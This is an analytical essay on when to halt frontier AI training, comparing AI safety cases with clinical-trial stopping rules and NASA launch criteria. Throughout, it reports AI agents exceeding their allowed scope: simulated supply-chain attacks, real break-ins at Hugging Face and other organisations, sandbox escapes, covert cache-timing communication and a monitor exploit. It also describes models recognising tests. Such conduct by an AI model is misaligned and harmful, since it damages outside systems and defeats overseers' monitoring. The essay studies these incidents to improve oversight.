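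AISI later tested more serious misbehaviour in a simulation, with OpenAI's protective cyber filters switched off. It counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope, by planting malicious code in software that others use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even after reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

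These rates don't show that Astra is worse behaved in general. OpenAI tested both models in realistic browsing and office settings and found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. Both findings may be correct, since one model can behave better than another at office work but worse when the task is hacking. But a developer who chose the test after seeing both results could pick the one that gave the verdict it wanted.

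Models can also recognise tests, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better than it would in real use, or it might attack more freely because nothing real seems to be at stake. Ivanov, in a forum post, quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found no extreme misalignment (pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend). But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought the results provided little evidence either way.

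Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that passing safety tests is reassuring only if the tests would reliably have caught a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. A pass lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests catch 90% of misaligned models, but only to about 8% if they catch 20%. Nobody knows whether the catch rate of current tests is closer to 90% or 20%.

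The second part of Prentice's criterion is most useful here. A developer who finds misbehaviour will usually train the model to stop. The training may remove the cause, or it may teach the model to misbehave only where testers can't see, and the measured rate falls in both cases. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes the question of whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

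### Real incidents

Real incidents are the closest of these stand-ins to the feared harm, because they involve actual damage and show how the model behaves outside a test. They can also reveal dangers that no tester had imagined. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health insurance statistics and accessed non-public files.

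The number of incidents is harder to interpret because it depends on how many systems are running, how they are set up and who is watching. Earlier in 2026, Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. AISI also had an incident while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. OpenAI reports that Sol took two unsanctioned actions in AISI's testing, and that AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. A clearer instruction might have prevented those actions without making the model safer.

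A company that improves its monitoring may record more incidents even as the actual danger falls, so a rule that halts work after a fixed number of incidents would reward the company that monitors least. A rule based on the severity of a single incident avoids part of this problem.

Minor events may not predict major ones, even when they are counted well. In CAST, non-fatal problems such as fainting and dangerous heart rhythms were equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Investigators who had watched only those events would have seen no reason to stop the trial.

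### A sequential test for unauthorised actions

A developer can repeat a test for misbehaviour as often as it likes and count the results, so it can apply the kind of sequential statistics used for interim analyses in clinical trials. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for AI benchmarks, mainly to save computing. Stopping once a score was precise to within 2.5 points reduced the testing needed by 80% across 206 models that handle images and text. Another rule in the paper ends a test once there is enough confidence that a model is above or below a threshold.

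They apply a Pocock-type boundary to batches of results. For a yes-or-no outcome, Wald's sequential test is simpler and allows a check after every run. Suppose a developer uses AISI's rates for supply-chain attacks, treating Sol's 6.3% as acceptable and Astra's 29.2% as unacceptable. The developer accepts a 5% chance (α) of halting a model whose true rate is 6.3%, and a 10% chance (β) of passing one whose true rate is 29.2%.

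After each run, the developer calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at 29.2% than at 6.3%. This likelihood ratio starts at 1 and changes as follows:

- A run with an unauthorised attack multiplies it by 0.292/0.063 = 4.63.
- A clean run multiplies it by 0.708/0.937 = 0.756.
- The developer halts the model if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 18.
- The developer passes the model if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) = 0.105.

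If the first two runs both contain an attack, the ratio is 4.63² = 21.5, and the developer halts the model. If the first eight runs are clean, the ratio is 0.106, just above the limit for passing. A ninth clean run takes it to 0.080, and the model passes. For other results, the boundaries are:

| Attacks so far | Halt if they all occur within | Pass if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot halt | Run 9 |
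| 1 | Cannot halt | Run 15 |
| 2 | 2 runs | Run 21 |
| 3 | 9 runs | Run 28 |

Whichever of the two rates is true, the test finishes within nine runs more than half the time, while a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits would need 21. The developer also cannot rerun the test until it passes, because every run counts towards the ratio.

Passing with nine clean runs, however, rules out only rates above about 28%, by the same calculation as for clean releases. A pass therefore shows that the model's rate is probably not as high as 29.2%, but it doesn't show that the rate is 6.3% or lower. A model with a true rate of 15% might pass or fail, so the developer should set the "unacceptable" rate at the lowest rate it would want to catch.

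The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in every run. Suppose its true attack rate is 29.2%, but it recognises three-quarters of the runs as tests and behaves well in those. It would then attack in only 7.3% of runs. The calculation would put its chance of passing with nine clean runs at about 4%, when the real chance would be about 50%.

The choice of 6.3% is also suspect, since it is "acceptable" here only because an earlier model behaved that way. A developer who had started from GPT-5.5, which completed no attacks, would have found 6.3% alarming. NASA came to accept burned O-rings through the same practice of setting each limit by the previous result.

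The test can show whether the rate of simulated attacks is nearer to 6.3% or 29.2% under these conditions, but not what either rate implies about the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows whether halving the rate would halve the chance of a disaster or leave it unchanged. A model that attacked rarely but very skilfully might be more dangerous than one that attacked often and clumsily.

### The case for an arbitrary limit

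There is a decent argument for choosing a limit anyway. The 5% significance level in trials is useful because investigators can't quietly replace it with a looser one, even though it is a convention and a P value of 0.049 is hardly stronger evidence than one of 0.051. A conventional limit for AI would also let outsiders compare companies and notice when one moved the limit.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes a related case for thresholds based on capability. It notes that a threshold stated as a probability of harm would measure risk directly but would be hard to apply reliably. The amount of computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. Six member companies had already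 adopted slight variations of the same threshold for biology, which a model crosses if it gives people with limited expertise significantly more help in making biological weapons than other available resources do.

The Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed definition, so each company has to use judgement. The laboratory trial shows why a number would help. Suppose the companies had agreed that doubling a novice's chance of success at a typical task was significant. The pooled estimate of 1.4 is below 2, but its plausible range extends to 2.62. The mid-2025 models would therefore pass if the limit applied to the estimate and fail if it applied to the top of the range, so the companies would also have had to decide beforehand which to use. Agreeing on the rule in advance matters even if 2 is an arbitrary choice.

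The main objection to a numerical limit is that it gives false assurance. People may come to treat everything below the limit as safe, and developers may train their models to score well on the test. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Such tests cover only dangers that someone has already imagined, and people can easily forget this when they see an exact score.

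This objection is strong against using a limit as permission to continue, but much weaker against using it as a reason to stop. A model that breaks into Zero Energy is capable of doing so, however difficult AISI made the test, whereas a model that fails may have had poor tools or a poor prompt, or may have recognised the test. The Forum recommends using its biology threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. If a limit used this way is too low, the usual result is extra testing and delay, though frequent false alarms would give companies a reason to raise it.

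Research can also make an arbitrary limit less arbitrary, as the flights through clouds did for NASA's lightning limits. AI developers can similarly check an easily run proxy against one closer to the harm, as the laboratory trial did for written biology tests. If a company published which results would make it tighten or loosen a limit, it would have less room to invent a reason later. But the lightning researchers could measure the electric field that triggers a strike, whereas AI developers can measure what a novice achieves in a laboratory or what a model does in a simulation, and have to estimate the remaining steps to a catastrophe without data.

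## Requiring evidence of safety before AI work goes on

A clinical trial continues unless its results cross a boundary, while a launch goes ahead only if it meets every criterion. These defaults differ most when evidence is missing. A trial usually goes on if its monitoring committee can't tell whether the drug is harming patients, but a launch team holds the rocket if it can't tell whether a cloud is dangerously charged.

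A clinical trial continues by default unless the results cross a stopping boundary, so its stopping rule works only as well as the measure of harm behind it. AI developers have no measure of catastrophe, and nobody knows what share of misaligned models current safety tests would catch. Under the trial's default, a developer could continue despite that uncertainty, because a model that passes its tests has not crossed any boundary. A launch goes ahead only if its commit criteria are met, and under that default the developer would first have to show that the tests catch most misaligned models.

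The launch default therefore works with a less exact measure of harm. Launch teams need a description of the conditions in which a launch is safe, current evidence that those conditions hold, and a willingness to stop fairly often when nothing is wrong. They don't calculate how likely lightning is to destroy a particular rocket. AI developers would find it harder than NASA does to stop when nothing is wrong, because weather usually clears within days, while evidence that a model is safe could take years to produce, and there may be no known way to produce it.

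Medicine combines the two defaults. A trial continues unless something looks wrong, but the company can't sell the drug until a regulator has accepted the results. The looser default is tolerable during a trial because only a limited number of people take the drug, with their consent and under medical supervision. An AI developer could make a similar distinction between a small training run in a sealed environment and a release to millions of people, provided that the environment stays sealed.

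### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often present evidence of safety as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to training as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risks. Someone must therefore decide which risks are acceptable before anyone can judge the case.

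Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that is good at hacking. A very short safety case might run as follows:

- **Claim:** During the next two weeks of training, the model will not reach any computer outside the developer's own cluster.
- **Argument:** To do so, it would have to break out of its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it works) and also escape the notice of the monitoring system. Both failures together are very unlikely.
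- **Evidence:** The developer's strongest models tried to break out 200 times and failed every time. When staff staged 100 breakouts, the monitoring system caught 95.
- **Rebuttal:** A model clever enough to break out may also be clever enough to hide it.

The 200 failed attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only a breakout rate above about 1.5% per attempt. If the monitoring system misses 5% of breakouts and the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most about 0.07% per attempt. The rebuttal is that the safeguards may not fail independently. If monitoring misses every successful breakout, the upper bound returns to about 1.5%, twenty times higher, and the evidence doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

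The case has another gap, because a training run can include so many attempts at tasks that even 0.07% would be far too high if the model tried to break out during each one. The developer needs a further argument, with its own evidence, that the model rarely tries. Such gaps are easier to find in a written case than in a list of test scores.

Requiring evidence of safety doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Engineers had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave later found that they had treated it as paperwork and missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

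An AI developer that judges the safety of its own work faces a similar temptation. In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back some of its training, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but it was defending its own work and stood to lose if its argument was rejected.

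### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring "structured safety documentation", ideally a full safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. As with a rocket launch, the default would be not to proceed without evidence of safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had required a halt to training only at its highest threshold.

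卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how approval would work:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it will train the model to behave, how it will contain the model and how it will monitor it.
2. A colleague from outside that team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the safety lead, the chief scientist and a head of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
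4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

The individual vetoes resemble the poll before a launch, when everyone has to answer "go". The written dissent makes a named person responsible for rebuttals. The Thiokol engineers' objections to launching Challenger would have been harder to lose if they had been in a written dissent that had to accompany the case for launch.

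In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI blogger thezvi called the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of them would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted board members and technical staff to hold vetoes too, because OpenAI had given every veto to one level of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count it as an incident when a model attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard blocks the attempt. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against any claim that the model rarely attempts such things.

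Dissents are also useful only if staff feel free to write them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

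The hardest part is deciding how much evidence is enough, and the proposal left that undefined. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify them. Until OpenAI sets an acceptable level of risk, each reviewer has to choose one, and outsiders can't tell whether an approval was a mistake. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its release.

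By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. This narrowed the gap in coverage, but the company wrote only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group.

### Approval by a regulator

OpenAI's process lets the company decide whether to proceed, whereas approval regulation gives that decision to a government agency. A firm cannot sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until the agency has accepted the evidence.

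The United States adopted this system for drugs after a disaster in 1937. A manufacturer checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it across the country without testing it for toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, which killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts this history and proposes an approval system for AI, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. The proposed system would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a set amount of computing power.

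| Stage | What the developer provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Details of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how its abilities will grow, and agreed safety and security measures | Verifies the measures and grants or refuses a Training Authorization |
| During training | A plan of experiments to meet each requirement | Monitors the run and sets the requirements for legal deployment, called the Certification Basis |
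| After training | The results of the experiments | Checks them against every requirement |
| Deployment | Continuing safety and security measures | Specifies the conditions under which the model may be used |

The forecast is the most useful idea here for anyone who can't measure harm. The regulator can compare it with the model's actual abilities at checkpoints during training. A large error shows that the developer doesn't understand the run well enough to predict it, which is a reason to pause whether or not the new ability is dangerous. AISI's wrong prediction about its hardest hacking test would have counted as such an error.

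*Certified Safe* cites the FAA's record to support using it as a model, with only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 until the report appeared. That figure excludes the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. A regulator that knows less about AI models than their developers do would also be under pressure to delegate.

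OpenAI has proposed international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", a phrase quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the standards would not involve licensing, mandatory pre-release checks or model approval. Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

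### What drug approval takes for granted

Carpenter and Ezell explain how requiring approval changes the way drug companies behave, in addition to letting the regulator block drugs. A company would usually release its product on less evidence than the regulator wants, so the regulator's veto makes it test more. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need the regulator's approval again.

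This arrangement assumes that the regulator can measure the risk. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI involves Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put credible probabilities on the possible harms. It's also harder to define the product, since many organisations may modify a model or connect it to other systems.

Drug approval also depends on the regulator being able to see what companies do. A company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people in the United States, and the FDA sees results on roughly the same schedule as the company. Selling a drug secretly is also difficult, partly because insurers won't pay for an unknown medicine. An AI developer, by contrast, can run a test overnight and discard the result without anyone outside the company knowing. It can also use a model for research and gain a great deal without ever selling it. *Certified Safe* lists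 such unsanctioned internal use as one of the main obstacles to its own scheme.

Observing developers looks easier than measuring risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies' conduct is visible partly because the law made them disclose it, and a government could likewise require AI developers to register training runs and log every safety test. They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few firms. Frontier AI has few because training is so expensive. But no law can make the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe measurable, so a regulator would still have to decide which indirect evidence to accept.

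### Apollo as a model

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay headed "Moonshot Safety", argues that developers should have to meet set safety criteria at each level of capability before moving to the next, instead of seeking a single approval. An independent body would have binding authority to halt them. Outside evaluators would get at least 60 working days with a new model. Developers could not use a model to help build or repair the tests for its own level of capability without an independent check. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to debug its own evaluation software under time pressure prompted this last rule.

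The essay argues that Apollo reached the Moon because NASA respected its gates. It claims that NASA skipped no step and that "No milestone was redefined after the fact to accommodate schedule pressure."

The decision to send Apollo 8 to the Moon contradicts much of this. NASA had planned to test the lunar module with a crew in low Earth orbit, then in a much higher orbit, before sending anyone to the Moon. By the summer of 1968 the module was late, the deadline to land by 1970 was approaching, and American officials feared that the Soviet Union would fly cosmonauts around the Moon first. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending Apollo 8 to lunar orbit without the module. NASA did so that December and dropped the high-orbit test.

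The change added risk. Apollo 8's rocket, the Saturn V, had flown only twice, never with a crew, and its second flight had suffered severe vibration and engine failures. Without a lunar module, the crew also had no spare engine to bring them home. Apollo 13's crew survived an explosion in 1970 by using their lunar module's engine and supplies.

The decision still has a good defence. NASA began studying it four months before launch and gave final approval only after Apollo 7 had tested the redesigned command module with a crew. It also kept the tests that were essential for a landing, flying the lunar module in Earth orbit on Apollo 9 and near the lunar surface on Apollo 10. The essay is therefore right that NASA didn't redefine success after a flight, but NASA did rearrange its gates and remove one, largely because of the schedule.

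The essay also contrasts NASA's 20-month halt after the Apollo 1 fire with a Soviet programme that "did not pause". NASA halted only crewed flights and flew three uncrewed Apollo missions during that time. The Soviet Union also stopped crewed flights, for 18 months, after Vladimir Komarov died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967. The race to the Moon is therefore poor evidence that whoever stops will win. The case for an independent body with the authority to halt work doesn't depend on the race, and Apollo 8 is a reason to give that body control over changes to the gates as well.

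### The missing envelope

NASA bases its launch commit criteria on the range of conditions in which a vehicle is certified to fly. Nobody can state a comparable range of abilities, tools and numbers of users within which an AI model is known to be safe. Without that range, a launch-style rule could block all frontier development, or it could let through any project that a committee happened to find persuasive.

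This is a serious objection to copying launch criteria now, but every safe operating range started out untested. Test pilots fly an aircraft slightly faster than anyone has flown it before, study the data, and then go a little faster. Staggered dosing in drug trials works similarly. An AI developer could take small, reversible steps and use what it learns from each to decide whether the next is safe.

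OpenAI has done some of this. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which a few staff used a model designed to work on its own for long periods. The model failed in ways the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, then restored limited access.

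An envelope also needs a scale, such as speed and altitude for an aircraft. OpenAI's leaders suggested one for AI in late 2026, when they proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would set these levels mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

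OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without any change in its perplexity. The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits.

Small steps have a statistical limit as well. If staff use a model in 1,000 sessions without a failure, they can rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 failures in a next stage of 10,000 sessions. That may be acceptable if a failure means a deleted file that someone can restore, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic. To show that the next stage has less than a 1% chance of even one failure, the developer would need about 300 times as many failure-free sessions as that stage will have.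 Each stage would therefore have to be far smaller than the one before, but developers want each to be larger.

A step may also be irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them. And a small increase in training can produce a large jump in ability, just as a small increase in an aircraft's speed can make its wings flutter violently. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes OpenAI's argument that gradual progress helps people learn about the risks, and its concession that some models may eventually pose unacceptable risks.

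In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi argues that step-by-step development can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but that repeatedly patching symptoms is like "sitting on a time bomb". Such patching also makes later sessions without failures weaker evidence of safety.

For catastrophic risks, developers can learn more by testing the barriers than by waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes and reach the internet. Staff can repeat such attacks thousands of times behind further barriers, so they can learn from a successful escape without anyone being harmed. The results could define an envelope for the sandbox, but only against attackers no more capable than the models that tested it. The developer would have to repeat the tests with a more capable model before relying on the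 sandbox to contain it.

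## Who can stop AI work and how it restarts

Finding a hole in a sandbox is useful only if someone stops the work that depends on the sandbox. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly after a model had reached systems it should not have. When the work resumed, the same company that had paused it judged that it was safe to continue.

| Halt | Trigger | Written beforehand? | Who decided | Condition for restarting |
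|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, announced in August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had reached Critical cyber ability | A threshold existed for Astra, but OpenAI cited no rule for a break-in | OpenAI, which named no person or committee | Stronger isolation of research environments and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic's pause of outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, July to August | Claude models' unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests | Anthropic cited no rule | Anthropic, which named no person or committee | Software that blocks escape attempts, and new practices for outside testers |
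| OpenAI's pause in training and testing its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | The 30-minute rule covered the activity behind an alert, not a company-wide pause | OpenAI | Repairs after simulated attacks, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no live internet |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | OpenAI referred to a "bar", but press reports give no figure | OpenAI | None reported |

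### What set off the halts

None of these halts began the way a trial's would, with a scheduled review of the data against a published limit. The GPT-6.1 Astra halt comes closest, because it followed poor results on tests before a planned release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. Requiring each model to behave at least as well as the last keeps standards from slipping, but it doesn't show that the last one was safe. AISI has since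 tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped any run on its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under new safety and security requirements. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

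A rule requiring OpenAI to halt after an escape would not have stopped the break-in, because nobody at the company knew about it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous systems, recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside testers' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments (the sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model trains) for several weeks. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had received no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits.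 A stopping rule based on those audits would therefore have allowed the models' release.

Anthropic's halt with the clearest conditions for restarting came in April, before it knew of the break-ins. Staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them, so Anthropic froze all changes to the environments for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could go back into training. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set exit criteria for each team to meet before returning. Anthropic's account omits the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were.

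Some evidence suggests that certifying environments addresses a real cause of misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems to succeed at its task. It had not behaved as badly before that training. But certification depends on the reviewers, and Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false. NASA's engineers had a similar reason to doubt the battery sensor on Artemis II, because trusting its reading would have stopped the launch.

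### Deciding when to restart

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes one method, in which agents passed information through tiny timing differences in a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found, gave its models stored web pages instead of live ones, and resumed training on 1 October.

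According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That is a lower standard than finding no way at all, because an agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that only the monitors would stop.

The monitors had weaknesses too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. When the two organisations published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they had not verified the repairs.

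When AstraZeneca paused its vaccine trials in 2020, it needed outside reviewers and regulators to agree before it could resume. NASA had a weaker outside check after the Columbia accident. The accident board listed 15 changes to make before the next flight, and a task group led by two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, judged NASA's progress in public but had no power to ground the Shuttle. In June 2005 the group found that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. Anyone could see which three NASA had not fully met, including one about debris from the fuel tank. NASA launched in July anyway, and a large piece of foam came off the tank.

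The standard for restarting may also need to be higher than the standard for stopping. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett suggest that a model that has failed a set of tests might have to pass a harder and more varied set before work resumes. A faulty model can easily pass a short series of tests. If a model attempts something forbidden in 5% of runs, a developer that restarts after 20 clean runs in a row would let it through 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one that requires 59 would do so about 5% of the time. The tests also need to be new, because the model may have learned to pass the old ones while staff were fixing it.

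### How AI overseers compare with a monitoring committee

A trial's data monitoring committee only advises the sponsor, but its advice carries weight because it has seen results that the sponsor has not. People who oversee AI developers have different strengths and weaknesses:

| Overseer | Independence | Access to evidence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring committee | Outsiders, though the sponsor usually appoints them | Sees results that the sponsor does not | Recommends, and the sponsor decides |
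| AI company's leaders and internal safety groups | None | Whatever staff record | Leaders can stop any project |
| Company board or board committee | Partial, because directors also have duties to the company | Mostly what managers report | Can overrule managers |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Separate organisations that need the company's permission to enter | What the company opens to them | None, but they may be able to publish |
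| External auditors | Separate firms, often with the company as their client | Records that the audit covers | None unless a law or contract grants it |

The largest difference is who sees the evidence first. In a trial the committee does, but an AI company's staff run the tests, see the scores and decide what to show anyone else. Even a completely independent overseer would have trouble objecting to a result the company didn't share.

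A company board has the formal power that a monitoring committee lacks. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, could delay a release over safety concerns. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its accounts of the August pause and Astra's safeguards, so the committee's role in those decisions is unclear.

Directors may also find their power hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned to the job within days. The board acted because it had lost confidence in Altman, not because of a stopping rule, but a board that halted an important model could face the same resistance.

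Outside evaluators could reduce the information gap. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding them inside AI companies. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals the same day, and Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement. An evaluator inside a company might see failed tests that would never appear in a public report. Perez objects that the proposals concern the pace of development and leave open who has the legal authority to stop a system that is already running. A company that can end an evaluator's access can also discourage criticism, much as a trial sponsor can by choosing the members of its monitoring committees.

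Both the voluntary accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 include a role for external auditors. An audit typically checks whether a company has followed its own controls, so it could expose a forgotten condition or an undisclosed waiver. It is less suited to stopping a fast-moving incident. Perez finds that US state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but give no one the power to interrupt a running system. An auditor could still help after a halt by verifying that the company had met its conditions before it restarted.

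### What each organisation loses by stopping

A drug company that stops a trial because the drug is harming patients usually loses the product, as Pfizer did with torcetrapib. But it also has reasons to stop, because a regulator may reject a dangerous drug and injured patients may sue. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

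NASA has no product to sell, and scrubbing a launch often delays it by only a few days. Its pressure to continue comes from schedules, budgets and political promises. If it launches when it should have stopped, it may lose its own astronauts and then have to ground the vehicle, as it did with the Shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger accident.

Like the drug company, an AI developer can lose a lot by stopping. Alaga and Schuett warn that a pause could mean losing market position and millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. But a developer generally doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model, and most of the people harmed by a catastrophe would be outside the company. In August 2026, Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings while taking different public positions on pausing. A listing could make delay more expensive, although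 investors would also dislike a serious accident.

The direct costs of OpenAI's response seem modest for a company of its size. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that investigating the Hugging Face break-in used $4 million to $15 million of computing. OpenAI put the continuing cost of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. Neither figure includes what a company loses by falling behind competitors that keep working.

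Developers can make stopping less disruptive by planning for it. Alaga and Schuett mention having other projects ready to use idle chips and not promising release dates. NASA similarly schedules several launch attempts so that calling one off doesn't end the mission.

### Pausing together

If a pause is costly mainly because competitors continue, the obvious remedy is for them to pause too. Anthropic called in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to do this, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had made a similar appeal in July. Alaga and Schuett had proposed such a scheme three years earlier, in five steps:

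1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
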